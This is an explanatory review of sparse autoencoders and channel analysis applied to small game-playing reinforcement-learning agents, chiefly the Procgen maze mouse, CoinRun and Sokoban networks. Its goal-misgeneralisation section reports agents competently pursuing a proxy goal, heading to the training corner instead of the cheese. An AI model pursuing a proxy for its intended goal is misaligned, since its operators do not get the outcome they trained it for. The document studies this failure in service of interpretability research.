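# Sparse autoencoders on Procgen, maze and gridworld reinforcement-learning policies

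## Small game-playing agents and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network as a short list of active units, in the hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name. Most work with SAEs concerns language models, but a few researchers have applied them to small agents that play video games and grid puzzles, where the things a network might represent (a wall, a key, the way to the exit) are few and visible on the screen. The direct evidence comes mainly from an agent that plays the maze game Heist, an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a set of networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. Two doubts apply to all of this work. The networks are small and their own play generates the data, which may be too little for an SAE to learn a stable set of units. Some of the networks' individual units are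 also already readable, so an SAE may add nothing.

### Policies, rewards and generated levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a number $r_t$, the reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives each action a probability, and a policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

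$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

the expected sum of future rewards from state $x$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a common setting for the games below, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value. Many of these agents have two outputs. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates $V^\pi$, and training uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

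Much of the work uses Procgen, a suite of 16 games that OpenAI introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In CoinRun, a character runs from the left end of a level past saws, enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. In Heist, the player must steal a gem from behind coloured locks, each of which needs a key of the same colour. Gridworlds are simpler, with an agent that occupies one square of a grid and moves up, down, left or right. Sokoban is similar, but the player also pushes boxes onto targets.

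Procgen generates a new level for each episode. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. Agents overfitted badly to the small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, the agents trained on levels in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several, but shuffling the order at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing general. An agent that has memorised a sequence of button presses doesn't need to represent a key as a key, so searching for readable features makes sense only where memorising fails.

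### Convolutional and recurrent layers

The usual Procgen network comes from the same IMPALA work. IMPALA is properly the name of a training system, but the name has stuck to the larger of its two networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and, in the original, 1.6 million parameters. A convolutional layer computes

$$h_{c,i,j} = \sum_{c'} \sum_{u,v} W_{c,c',u,v}\; x_{c',\,i+u,\,j+v} + b_c ,$$

where $i,j$ is a position in the grid and $c$ is a channel, one of the layer's feature maps. The weights $W$ carry no index for position: the layer applies the same small pattern detector everywhere. A channel that responds to cheese in one part of the maze will therefore respond to it in most others.

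Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent of this 15-layer design with 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels of 16 × 16 positions, or 32,768 numbers. These can be read as 128 pictures or as 256 square-wise vectors, one per position, each with 128 numbers. Autoencoders on convolutional layers usually take the vectors as input, because the layer applies the same weights at every position, so all 256 vectors are the same kind of data. An autoencoder that took all 32,768 numbers at once would have to learn "cheese" again for every place the cheese can be. A vector does not correspond exactly to one maze square. It also carries information about its neighbourhood, and since the maze has 25 × 25 squares, each position covers about one and a half squares in each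 direction.

That network computes its output from the current image alone. A recurrent layer also keeps a state and updates it at every step, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent with three convolutional recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer carries forward two grids of state with 32 channels each, so every square of the 10 × 10 puzzle has 64 numbers per layer and 192 in all. Because of this state, the same image can produce different vectors for the same square, depending on what happened earlier. Most Procgen agents keep no state. Cobbe and colleagues designed the default games to need little memory, and recurrent and non-recurrent policies perform about equally well on them.

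### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Much of the interest in the internals of these agents comes from a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse on mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still navigated the maze, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it for reaching the cheese. But in every training maze, going to the corner earned exactly the same reward as going to the cheese, so training did not favour one goal over the other. Goal misgeneralisation differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck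 or acts at random.

When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese vary within progressively larger regions near the corner, behaviour in fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues examined a maze agent from this series that was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, it sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

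The other experiments test different kinds of ambiguity. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and agents later ran past coins placed elsewhere. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A mouse that had learned to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it picked the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a game adapted from Heist, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display.

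Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable. The critic assigned its highest value to states just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic share convolutional layers, so a feature in those layers that looks like "the goal" may feed the critic and have little to do with what the agent does. Only intervening on the feature can show whether it affects the agent's behavior.

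Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for misgeneralisation, which compares a trajectory's probability under a mixture of goal-seeking policies, $p_{\text{agt}}$, with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies, $p_{\text{dev}}$. Misgeneralisation means low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. On a 20 × 20 gridworld, trajectories toward the old goal position scored 14.1 on $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ and 30 on $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ (lower is more probable), while a capability failure scored 72 and 69. These trajectories came from hand-written rules, not from trained networks, so they test the definition but provide little evidence about the Procgen agents. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments, which is one reason to look inside the network instead.

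### Superposition

The simplest way to look inside a network is to inspect its channels one at a time, which works if each channel represents one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why it might not. They treat features (properties of the input that the network represents) as directions in activation space. If features with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are present, the activation is $\sum_i a_i \mathbf{w}_i$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

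Their demonstration trains a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features are usually present, the network keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stores all five in a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint presence of others. The interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can filter much of it out. When features share dimensions in this way, a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

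However, a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which distinguishes the channel axes from other directions and gives the network some incentive to align its features with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and list the neurons of convolutional networks as an example. A privileged basis does not guarantee alignment, and they say it is very unclear how far their toy-model results carry over to real networks.

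### The autoencoder and its measures

An SAE tries to recover the feature directions without labels. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries (here, a square-wise vector), maps it to a wider vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $n$ entries, and rebuilds the original:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

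Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent. Each column $\mathbf{d}_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The classic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the latents, which drives most of them to zero. Halving a latent and doubling its decoder column would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing every decoder column at length 1 prevents this.

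The L1 penalty also shrinks latents that ought to be large. The TopK version avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest latents:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\, K\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses this form with 2,048 latents and $K = 64$. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE to assign credit during reinforcement learning. Its SAE uses the BatchTopK variant, which selects the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs. This suits game screens in principle, because a stretch of blank wall can use fewer latents than a square with a key on it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent for a rule game, keeps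 the L1 penalty and adds a third loss term, the error of a linear map that predicts the agent's action scores from $\mathbf{f}$. This favours latents that matter for decisions, but the dictionary no longer describes the activations alone.

Four measures recur. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; under TopK it cannot exceed $K$. The expansion factor is $n/d$. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes from 768 dimensions to 8,192 latents, a factor of about 10.7. A dead latent never activates on a large sample of inputs and so wastes a place in the dictionary. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), another study of robot models, counters this with an extra loss that sets inactive latents to work on whatever error the active ones leave. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces,

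$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation. The aircraft autoencoder reaches 0.9978 on held-out images.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and a square of a Heist level may hold a key, a lock or a gem. The network can store all three by spacing their directions evenly around a circle:

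$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{key}} = (1,\,0), \quad \mathbf{d}_{\text{lock}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \mathbf{d}_{\text{gem}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Neither channel can be interpreted alone, because the first is negative for both locks and gems, and the second is zero for both a key and an empty square. We can build an SAE with three latents, no biases, and these directions as both encoder rows and decoder columns.

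| On the square | Activation | Encoder output before ReLU | Latents (key, lock, gem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Lock, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Gem, strength 2 | (−1, −1.73) | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Key and lock, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

For single objects, the ReLU removes the interference and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. An L1 penalty would make the reconstruction slightly inexact. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lock latent that minimises $(2 - f)^2 + 0.2f$ is 1.9, not 2. The method depends on features being sparse, because it fails when objects share a square. When key and lock do, both latents have half their proper strength. No other encoder weights would get every pair right, because the three directions sum to zero. For the same reason, all three objects at equal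 strength would look like an empty square.

A dictionary with four latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each channel, also reconstructs every activation exactly, so its explained variance is 1 too. But it represents a lock with two latents of total size 2.73, instead of one latent of size 2. Only the preference for sparsity favours the dictionary whose latents have meaning, so high explained variance is no evidence that an autoencoder has found anything beyond the channels. If the network had stored only two features, one on each channel, the best possible dictionary would have been a copy of the channels.

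### What small agents offer the method, and what they lack

Sparse autoencoder latents are easier to check in games than in text because the simulator records where every wall, key and piece of cheese is. Researchers can label the activation vector for each square and count how often a supposed "lock" latent fires on locks and how often it fires elsewhere. They can also move the cheese and see whether a cheese latent's activation moves with it. The same labels let them train a linear probe, a simple supervised classifier on the activations, as a baseline for what the autoencoder finds without labels. Objects are also sparse, since a maze has one piece of cheese and hundreds of other squares, and both superposition and recovering features from it require sparsity.

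But these networks may represent so few concepts that the concepts don't need to share channels. A square in Heist can show about ten kinds of thing (keys and locks in three colours, the gem, the player, walls and floor), so a layer of 128 channels could give each its own. Plans and routes add to the count, perhaps greatly, since a network may also represent directions and distances. Even then, individual channels can be readable without a sparse autoencoder. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that many channels of a Sokoban network directly represent upcoming moves, and Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese. Using eleven channels for one object doesn't suggest a shortage of channels, though those channels could also represent other things.

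Dictionary size is hard to choose for narrow layers. A layer with 32 channels and an expansion factor of 8 gives 256 latents. If the layer represents a few dozen concepts, the extra latents must either die or split a concept into narrower ones, such as "box with a wall on its left", and two training runs may split it differently.

The data are also repetitive. A 200-step episode in the maze network yields 51,200 per-square vectors, but the walls do not move and successive frames differ in only a few squares, so the number of independent examples is far smaller. The policy also affects which states are sampled, and a competent agent seldom enters dead ends. The problem is worst for concepts that always occur together. Suppose "cheese" and "corner" have perpendicular directions with strengths $a$ and $b$, and every maze in the sample has its cheese in the corner. The L1 penalty is then $a +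 b$ for two separate latents but only $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ for one merged latent, so the autoencoder will merge them. An SAE trained on the mouse's own training mazes would thus tend to lose the distinction between cheese and corner, which is essential for studying goal misgeneralisation.

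## Finding which channels already track the goal

The baseline for any autoencoder is what we can already learn from the network's own channels. The best-studied case is a maze policy whose mouse sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. An agent trying only to reach the cheese quickly would ignore straight-line distances,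 since it has to walk around the walls. The mouse's choice therefore seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks on the screen, which a convolutional layer can represent directly.

### Eleven channels found by eye

To find that representation, the team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the activations at the 128-channel layer about halfway through, which they call the cheese vector. Mini and colleagues report in their first write-up of the project that Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels this vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse's pull toward the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and he saw no other change in its behaviour.

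The team had also built a maze editor that redrew the activations whenever someone moved the cheese. They used it to look through the channels and listed eleven, about one in twelve, whose positive values followed the cheese around the maze: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

The researchers picked these eleven channels by eye, without a numerical score or cut-off, so they may have missed cheese channels that were harder to spot. They might have passed over a channel that responded to both cheese and dead ends because it looked too messy, though a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixed signals.

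Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector once for each maze, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted it from the activations at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse turned toward the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance alone. Adding the vector did almost nothing. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The most likely explanation is that subtraction hides the cheese at one place on the screen, although in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently than it did when the cheese was actually removed.

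A single comparison of two images gives a cheese vector without any training, which makes it a simple alternative to any cheese latent. A latent would have the advantage of applying at every position, whereas the cheese vector works only near one location.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, the maze walls should not affect them. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. They ran the network on maze A, replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from an unrelated maze B, and let the rest of the network finish its computation. The mouse should then act as though the cheese were where it is in maze B, so its behavior should stay the same if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

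Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels carry the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they carry other information too.

A stricter version of the test gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square and added a control with eleven randomly chosen channels from the rest of the layer.

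| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Cheese position matters for the first group and not for the control, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of the disturbance from a random swap (0.88 out of 1.26) occurs even when the cheese stays in the same place. Channels that encoded only the cheese's position should have shown almost no change in that case, but these changed more than the control did. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than they expected, and suggest that their selection favoured channels with a large effect on behaviour of any kind. A small comparison supports this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while resampling channel 52, which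 they picked at random, changed them by 0.06% both times. The averages also include many corridor squares, where the mouse has only one sensible move, so they understate the effect at forks.

### Steering the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues changed one of 32,768 activations, setting a single position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

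To measure this, they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route to the target,

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $s_0$ is the start, $s_t$ is the target and $a_i$ is the action that leads from each square to the next. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route. The root removes the effect of length, which lets near and far targets share a scale. With the cheese removed, the average over all open squares of 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one position in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

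The small gap between the two probabilities compounds over a route. With the same probability at each of ten steps, 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target and 0.695 gives 2.6%. Both chances are low because they leave out walks where the mouse takes a wrong turn, comes back and still reaches the target.

The edits work best for target squares near the path from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. On 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues edited the seven channels they considered most effective, and the path probability fell as the target moved away from that path. Some of this decline is unrelated to the edit, since the unedited mouse also rarely visits those squares. The ratio of edited to unedited probability stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helps everywhere, though not enough far from the mouse's usual route. The data are most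 limited at the largest distances, because only big mazes have squares that far from the path.

Moving the real cheese to a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore also track cheese in other ways, either outside the eleven channels or in combinations of channels that no single picture shows. Researchers could use a dictionary to look for these other ways of tracking it.

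Not all of the eleven channels affect behaviour in the same way. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 changed behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. This difference was visible only through editing, because all three channels follow the cheese in the maze editor.

A reader of the first write-up asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might simply encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that motivation must eventually reduce to simpler parts, and that he used the phrase for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. The experiments fit both descriptions, because a mouse that wants cheese will go where it believes the cheese is, even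 if that belief is false. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly, which favours the reader's interpretation. A vector that encoded desire for cheese should have strengthened the behaviour, whereas one that encoded the cheese's location would add nothing when the mouse could already see the cheese.

### Walls, corners and the limits of clustering

The cheese channels are in the middle of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) starts with the first convolutional layer of the same network. Its feature maps respond to walls, paths and corners, but none responds specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In a layer in the next part of the network, several maps respond near the mouse, with peaks slightly below its position, but still none responds only to the cheese.

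Trim and Grayston then looked at the whole vector at each square, which has one value per channel. Every pixel in the input image is close to one of four colours (dark brown, light brown, yellow and grey), although the three colour channels could encode millions. They reasoned that the vectors in deeper layers might also fall into a small number of groups. They grouped the vectors with standard clustering algorithms, then corrected the groups by hand with a viewer that rotates high-dimensional data.

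This worked well in the first layer, where every group corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, a straight stretch of wall or path, or a corner. Each type of corner split into four groups, perhaps because the layer's 3 × 3 filter can cover a corner from four positions. The mouse and cheese vectors lay far from all the others and scattered in different directions, so one algorithm put each of them in a group of its own. No single channel's feature map in this layer marks the cheese, but the 64 channels together separate it from everything else. A method that works on directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, could therefore find something here that reading channels one at a time misses.

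Clustering failed at the layer with channel 55, where one algorithm put most of the positions in one huge group and left the rest in groups of one. Trim and Grayston suggest that the representation there may be more abstract, that the network may have discarded details such as short dead ends, or that it may keep different information in perpendicular subspaces. If they are right about the subspaces, clustering is the wrong tool, because it gives each vector exactly one label, and a vector that carries both "near the cheese" and "wall above" belongs to two groups. An autoencoder allows several latents to be active at once, so it could succeed here. This study alone doesn't establish that, because the discussion of the clusters rests largely on a single maze and Trim and Grayston judged the groups by eye.

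### Channels that say which way to go

A follow-up project on the same mouse examined the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers that turn information about where things are into action probabilities. It built two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the cheese lies up from the mouse in one and to the right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activations differed most between them.

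Channel 121 stood out because its activations, summed over all positions, were about 36 when the route to the cheese led up and below 11 otherwise, both in the original pair and in rotated copies. Other channels in the same layer seemed to represent "right", "left" or "down", or either of two directions, such as "down or left". In mazes like those from training, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up.

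That meaning fails when the cheese is outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Channel 73, the "right" channel, shows this most clearly. The project looked at cases where the mouse stood on a decision square and the sum for channel 73 was above 30. With the cheese in its training area, the cheese was to the right in 98% of these cases, and the mouse went right in all of those. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but this led toward the cheese in only 33% and toward the corner in the other 65%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to the cheese on average.

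Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects what the mouse does. In 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is seldom useful, the normal mouse found the cheese 40% of the time, and the mouse with channel 121 zeroed found it 52% of the time. The gain shows that the channel pushes the mouse upward, though the test used mazes where that push was likely to do harm. Zeroing suits this channel only because its normal values are often near zero. Another channel in the layer never drops below about 20, so setting it to zero would put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches.

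So the channel means something like "go up", which coincided with "the cheese is up" during training. Someone who labelled the channel from training mazes alone would write "cheese is up" and be wrong about two-thirds of the time in the cases that matter most. An autoencoder latent with the same activation pattern could be mislabelled in the same way. Interpreting either one requires test mazes where "go up" and "the cheese is up" don't coincide.

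### Hazards in CoinRun

The maze has cheese as a goal but no dangers, so the best evidence about obstacles comes from CoinRun. Mini and colleagues compare their edits to those of a 2020 project in which researchers blinded a CoinRun agent to particular objects through small, targeted changes to its network. That agent had no memory and trained for about 2 billion time steps. Its network had only five convolutional layers, and the researchers focused on the third, which had 32 channels, because readable features were much harder to find in the others.

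They used nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older way of breaking activations into parts. They collected a few thousand frames of play and wrote the activations as a matrix $A$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. The method finds two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx W H .$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $H$ is a direction in channel space, and $W$ holds the strength of each direction at each position. The researchers got clearer results when they factorised attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributes to the critic's value estimate. For a layer with activations $a$ and a critic that computes $F(a)$ from them, the attribution is

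$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha \odot a ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Its entries add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split them into positive and negative parts before factorising. With $k = 4$, they got one direction each for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

The formula resembles the decoder of an SAE, since both rebuild activations from nonnegative amounts of a set of directions. However, the CoinRun factorisation reduced 32 channels to 4 or 16 directions, while an SAE's dictionary is usually wider than the layer. Factorisation also has no penalty that keeps most directions inactive, and it doesn't allow directions to have negative entries. It therefore could not have recovered the key, lock and gem directions from the two-channel example, because two of them have negative entries.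 It can only group channels that work together, and in practice it barely did that, because the directions came out close to single channels. The results are therefore mostly evidence about the channels themselves.

To check that a direction $\mathbf{v}$ really carried a hazard, the researchers removed it from the weights. They multiplied the filters of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2},$$

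which deletes the part of each activation vector that lies along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the rest. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and counted what killed it.

| Agent | Killed by buzzsaw | By enemy moving left | By enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

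The buzzsaw edit raised deaths by buzzsaw about 34-fold and barely changed deaths from other causes. The enemy edit also affected deaths from enemies moving right. This is partly an artifact of how deaths are categorized, since enemies can turn around.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit had only about 40% of the effect of making them invisible. Repeated editing reached roughly 50% before it damaged other abilities. As with the cheese, the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the one that was easy to find.

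The labels on such directions can also mislead. The researchers named each direction after the image patches that activated it most strongly. One of them later pointed out that a direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw, although all its top examples contain one. Top examples show only a feature's strongest activations, and a feature can respond weakly to other things much more often. The coin direction also responded to a small white square that the game paints in the top-left corner of the screen when the agent runs right at full speed, so it indicates speed in that corner and coins elsewhere. An autoencoder that pools vectors from all positions would probably combine the two, unless the other channels distinguish them.

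Features were easier to interpret in networks trained on more levels. The researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged which features made sense. On average, they accepted 20% of features in the networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. They call these judgements subjective and noisy, and the judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. Still, the trend fits the memorisation that Cobbe and colleagues found on small sets of levels, and it suggests that the training levels can matter as much as the interpretation method.

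### One object, many channels

The network represents both the cheese and the buzzsaw redundantly, in more than one place. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) helps show the extent of this redundancy by using linear probes on the same mouse network. One probe was trained to detect whether an empty 15 × 15 maze contained cheese, using only the $k$ activations that correlated best with the answer. It needed more than 100 activations after the first residual block, more than 50 after the next, and only one at the layer with the eleven cheese channels. Predicting the distance between mouse and cheese was harder at that layer. The probe explained 98% of the variance, but it used 10,000 activations.

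The single-activation result is less impressive than it sounds. A convolutional layer passes information only a short distance, so at this depth an activation near the centre can receive information from all of a 15 × 15 maze but not all of a 25 × 25 one. The mazes also had no walls, which put them far from anything in training, and the study did not intervene on the activations it found.

The results are less clear-cut for a different maze agent. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a simplified IMPALA network whose layers multiply the outputs of two linear maps instead of applying a ReLU. They trained probes to detect cheese at one fixed position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. After most layers, the probes had F1 scores between 99% and 100%; F1 accounts for both missed detections and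 false alarms. They then split one probe's weights into components, each pairing a pattern over channels with a pattern over positions. The largest component accounted for 30% of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 components to reach 90%.

One activation is enough in one network and a probe needs 16 components in the other, but these results are compatible. When many channels carry the same information, a probe can succeed by using one of them or by spreading its weights across all of them. The network itself may use fewer than 16 components, and some of the spread may be noise in the probe's weights.

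The autoencoder could make modest use of this redundancy. If eleven channels rise and fall together wherever there is cheese, the sparsest description is a single latent whose decoder column has large entries on all eleven. Such a latent would be easier to use than a list of channel numbers, and it could include channels that people missed by eye. But it might also merge channel 42 with channel 55, although the rest of the network uses them differently. To count as an improvement, the latent would have to steer the mouse better than the 0.695 that Mini and colleagues reached by editing all eleven channels, or separate more cleanly under resampling than 0.88% against 1.26%.

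These targets come from one network. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents, each with a different size of corner region for the cheese, and the behavioural regressions gave broadly similar results for the agents that pursued cheese outside the corner. But Mini and colleagues report a channel search only for the agent with the 5 × 5 corner, and most of the follow-ups reuse that agent. What channels encode can vary between agents. In the Sokoban network of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, single channels encode future moves, while in a Heist agent several goals share channels.

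## Collecting activations from a trained policy

An autoencoder's dictionary is limited by which activations go into each input vector and which games the vectors come from. A wider dictionary or a longer training run can't make up for a poor choice of either.

### One vector per square

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that plays Heist. The paper takes its autoencoder design from Gorton (2024), *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which studied an image classifier. The autoencoder encodes the square-wise vector $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ at each position $(i,j)$ with the same weights, which makes it a 1 × 1 convolution. This produces one map per latent on the same grid as the channels, so a researcher can lay a latent's map over the game screen, as Mini and colleagues did with channel 55.

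The alternative is to flatten the layer into one long vector per frame. For the maze layer with 128 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, an expansion factor of 4 gives these sizes:

| | Square-wise | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Input width | 128 | 32,768 |
| Latents | 512 | 131,072 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 131,072 | 8.6 billion |
| Training vectors per frame | 256 | 1 |

The flattened autoencoder would have about 2,500 times as many weights as the maze network has parameters, and far fewer examples to train on.

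In the square-wise version, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ does not include $i$ or $j$, so a latent can mean "cheese in the top-right corner" only if the channels themselves carry information about the corner. They may, since convolutions usually pad the edge of the image with zeros, which later layers can detect. The latent maps still show where each latent was active. But the fully connected layers that follow have a separate weight for each channel at each position, so the same latent can push the agent up when it is active on one square and left when it is active on another.

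An autoencoder that encodes each square's activation vector separately can't learn patterns wider than one square, unless the network has already combined them into a single vector. If a network marks a planned route by activating a "path" channel on ten squares, the autoencoder receives ten separate vectors and can learn "path" but not that particular route. An autoencoder trained on the flattened activations of the whole grid could learn the route as one latent, but it would need another latent for every other route.

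A fully connected layer has no grid, so it gives only one vector per frame. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* likewise saves one vector for each decision. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* describes an image generator with a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which gives 256 vectors. Attention lets those patches exchange information, so one patch's vector can contain information about distant parts of the picture more easily than a vector from a convolutional layer can.

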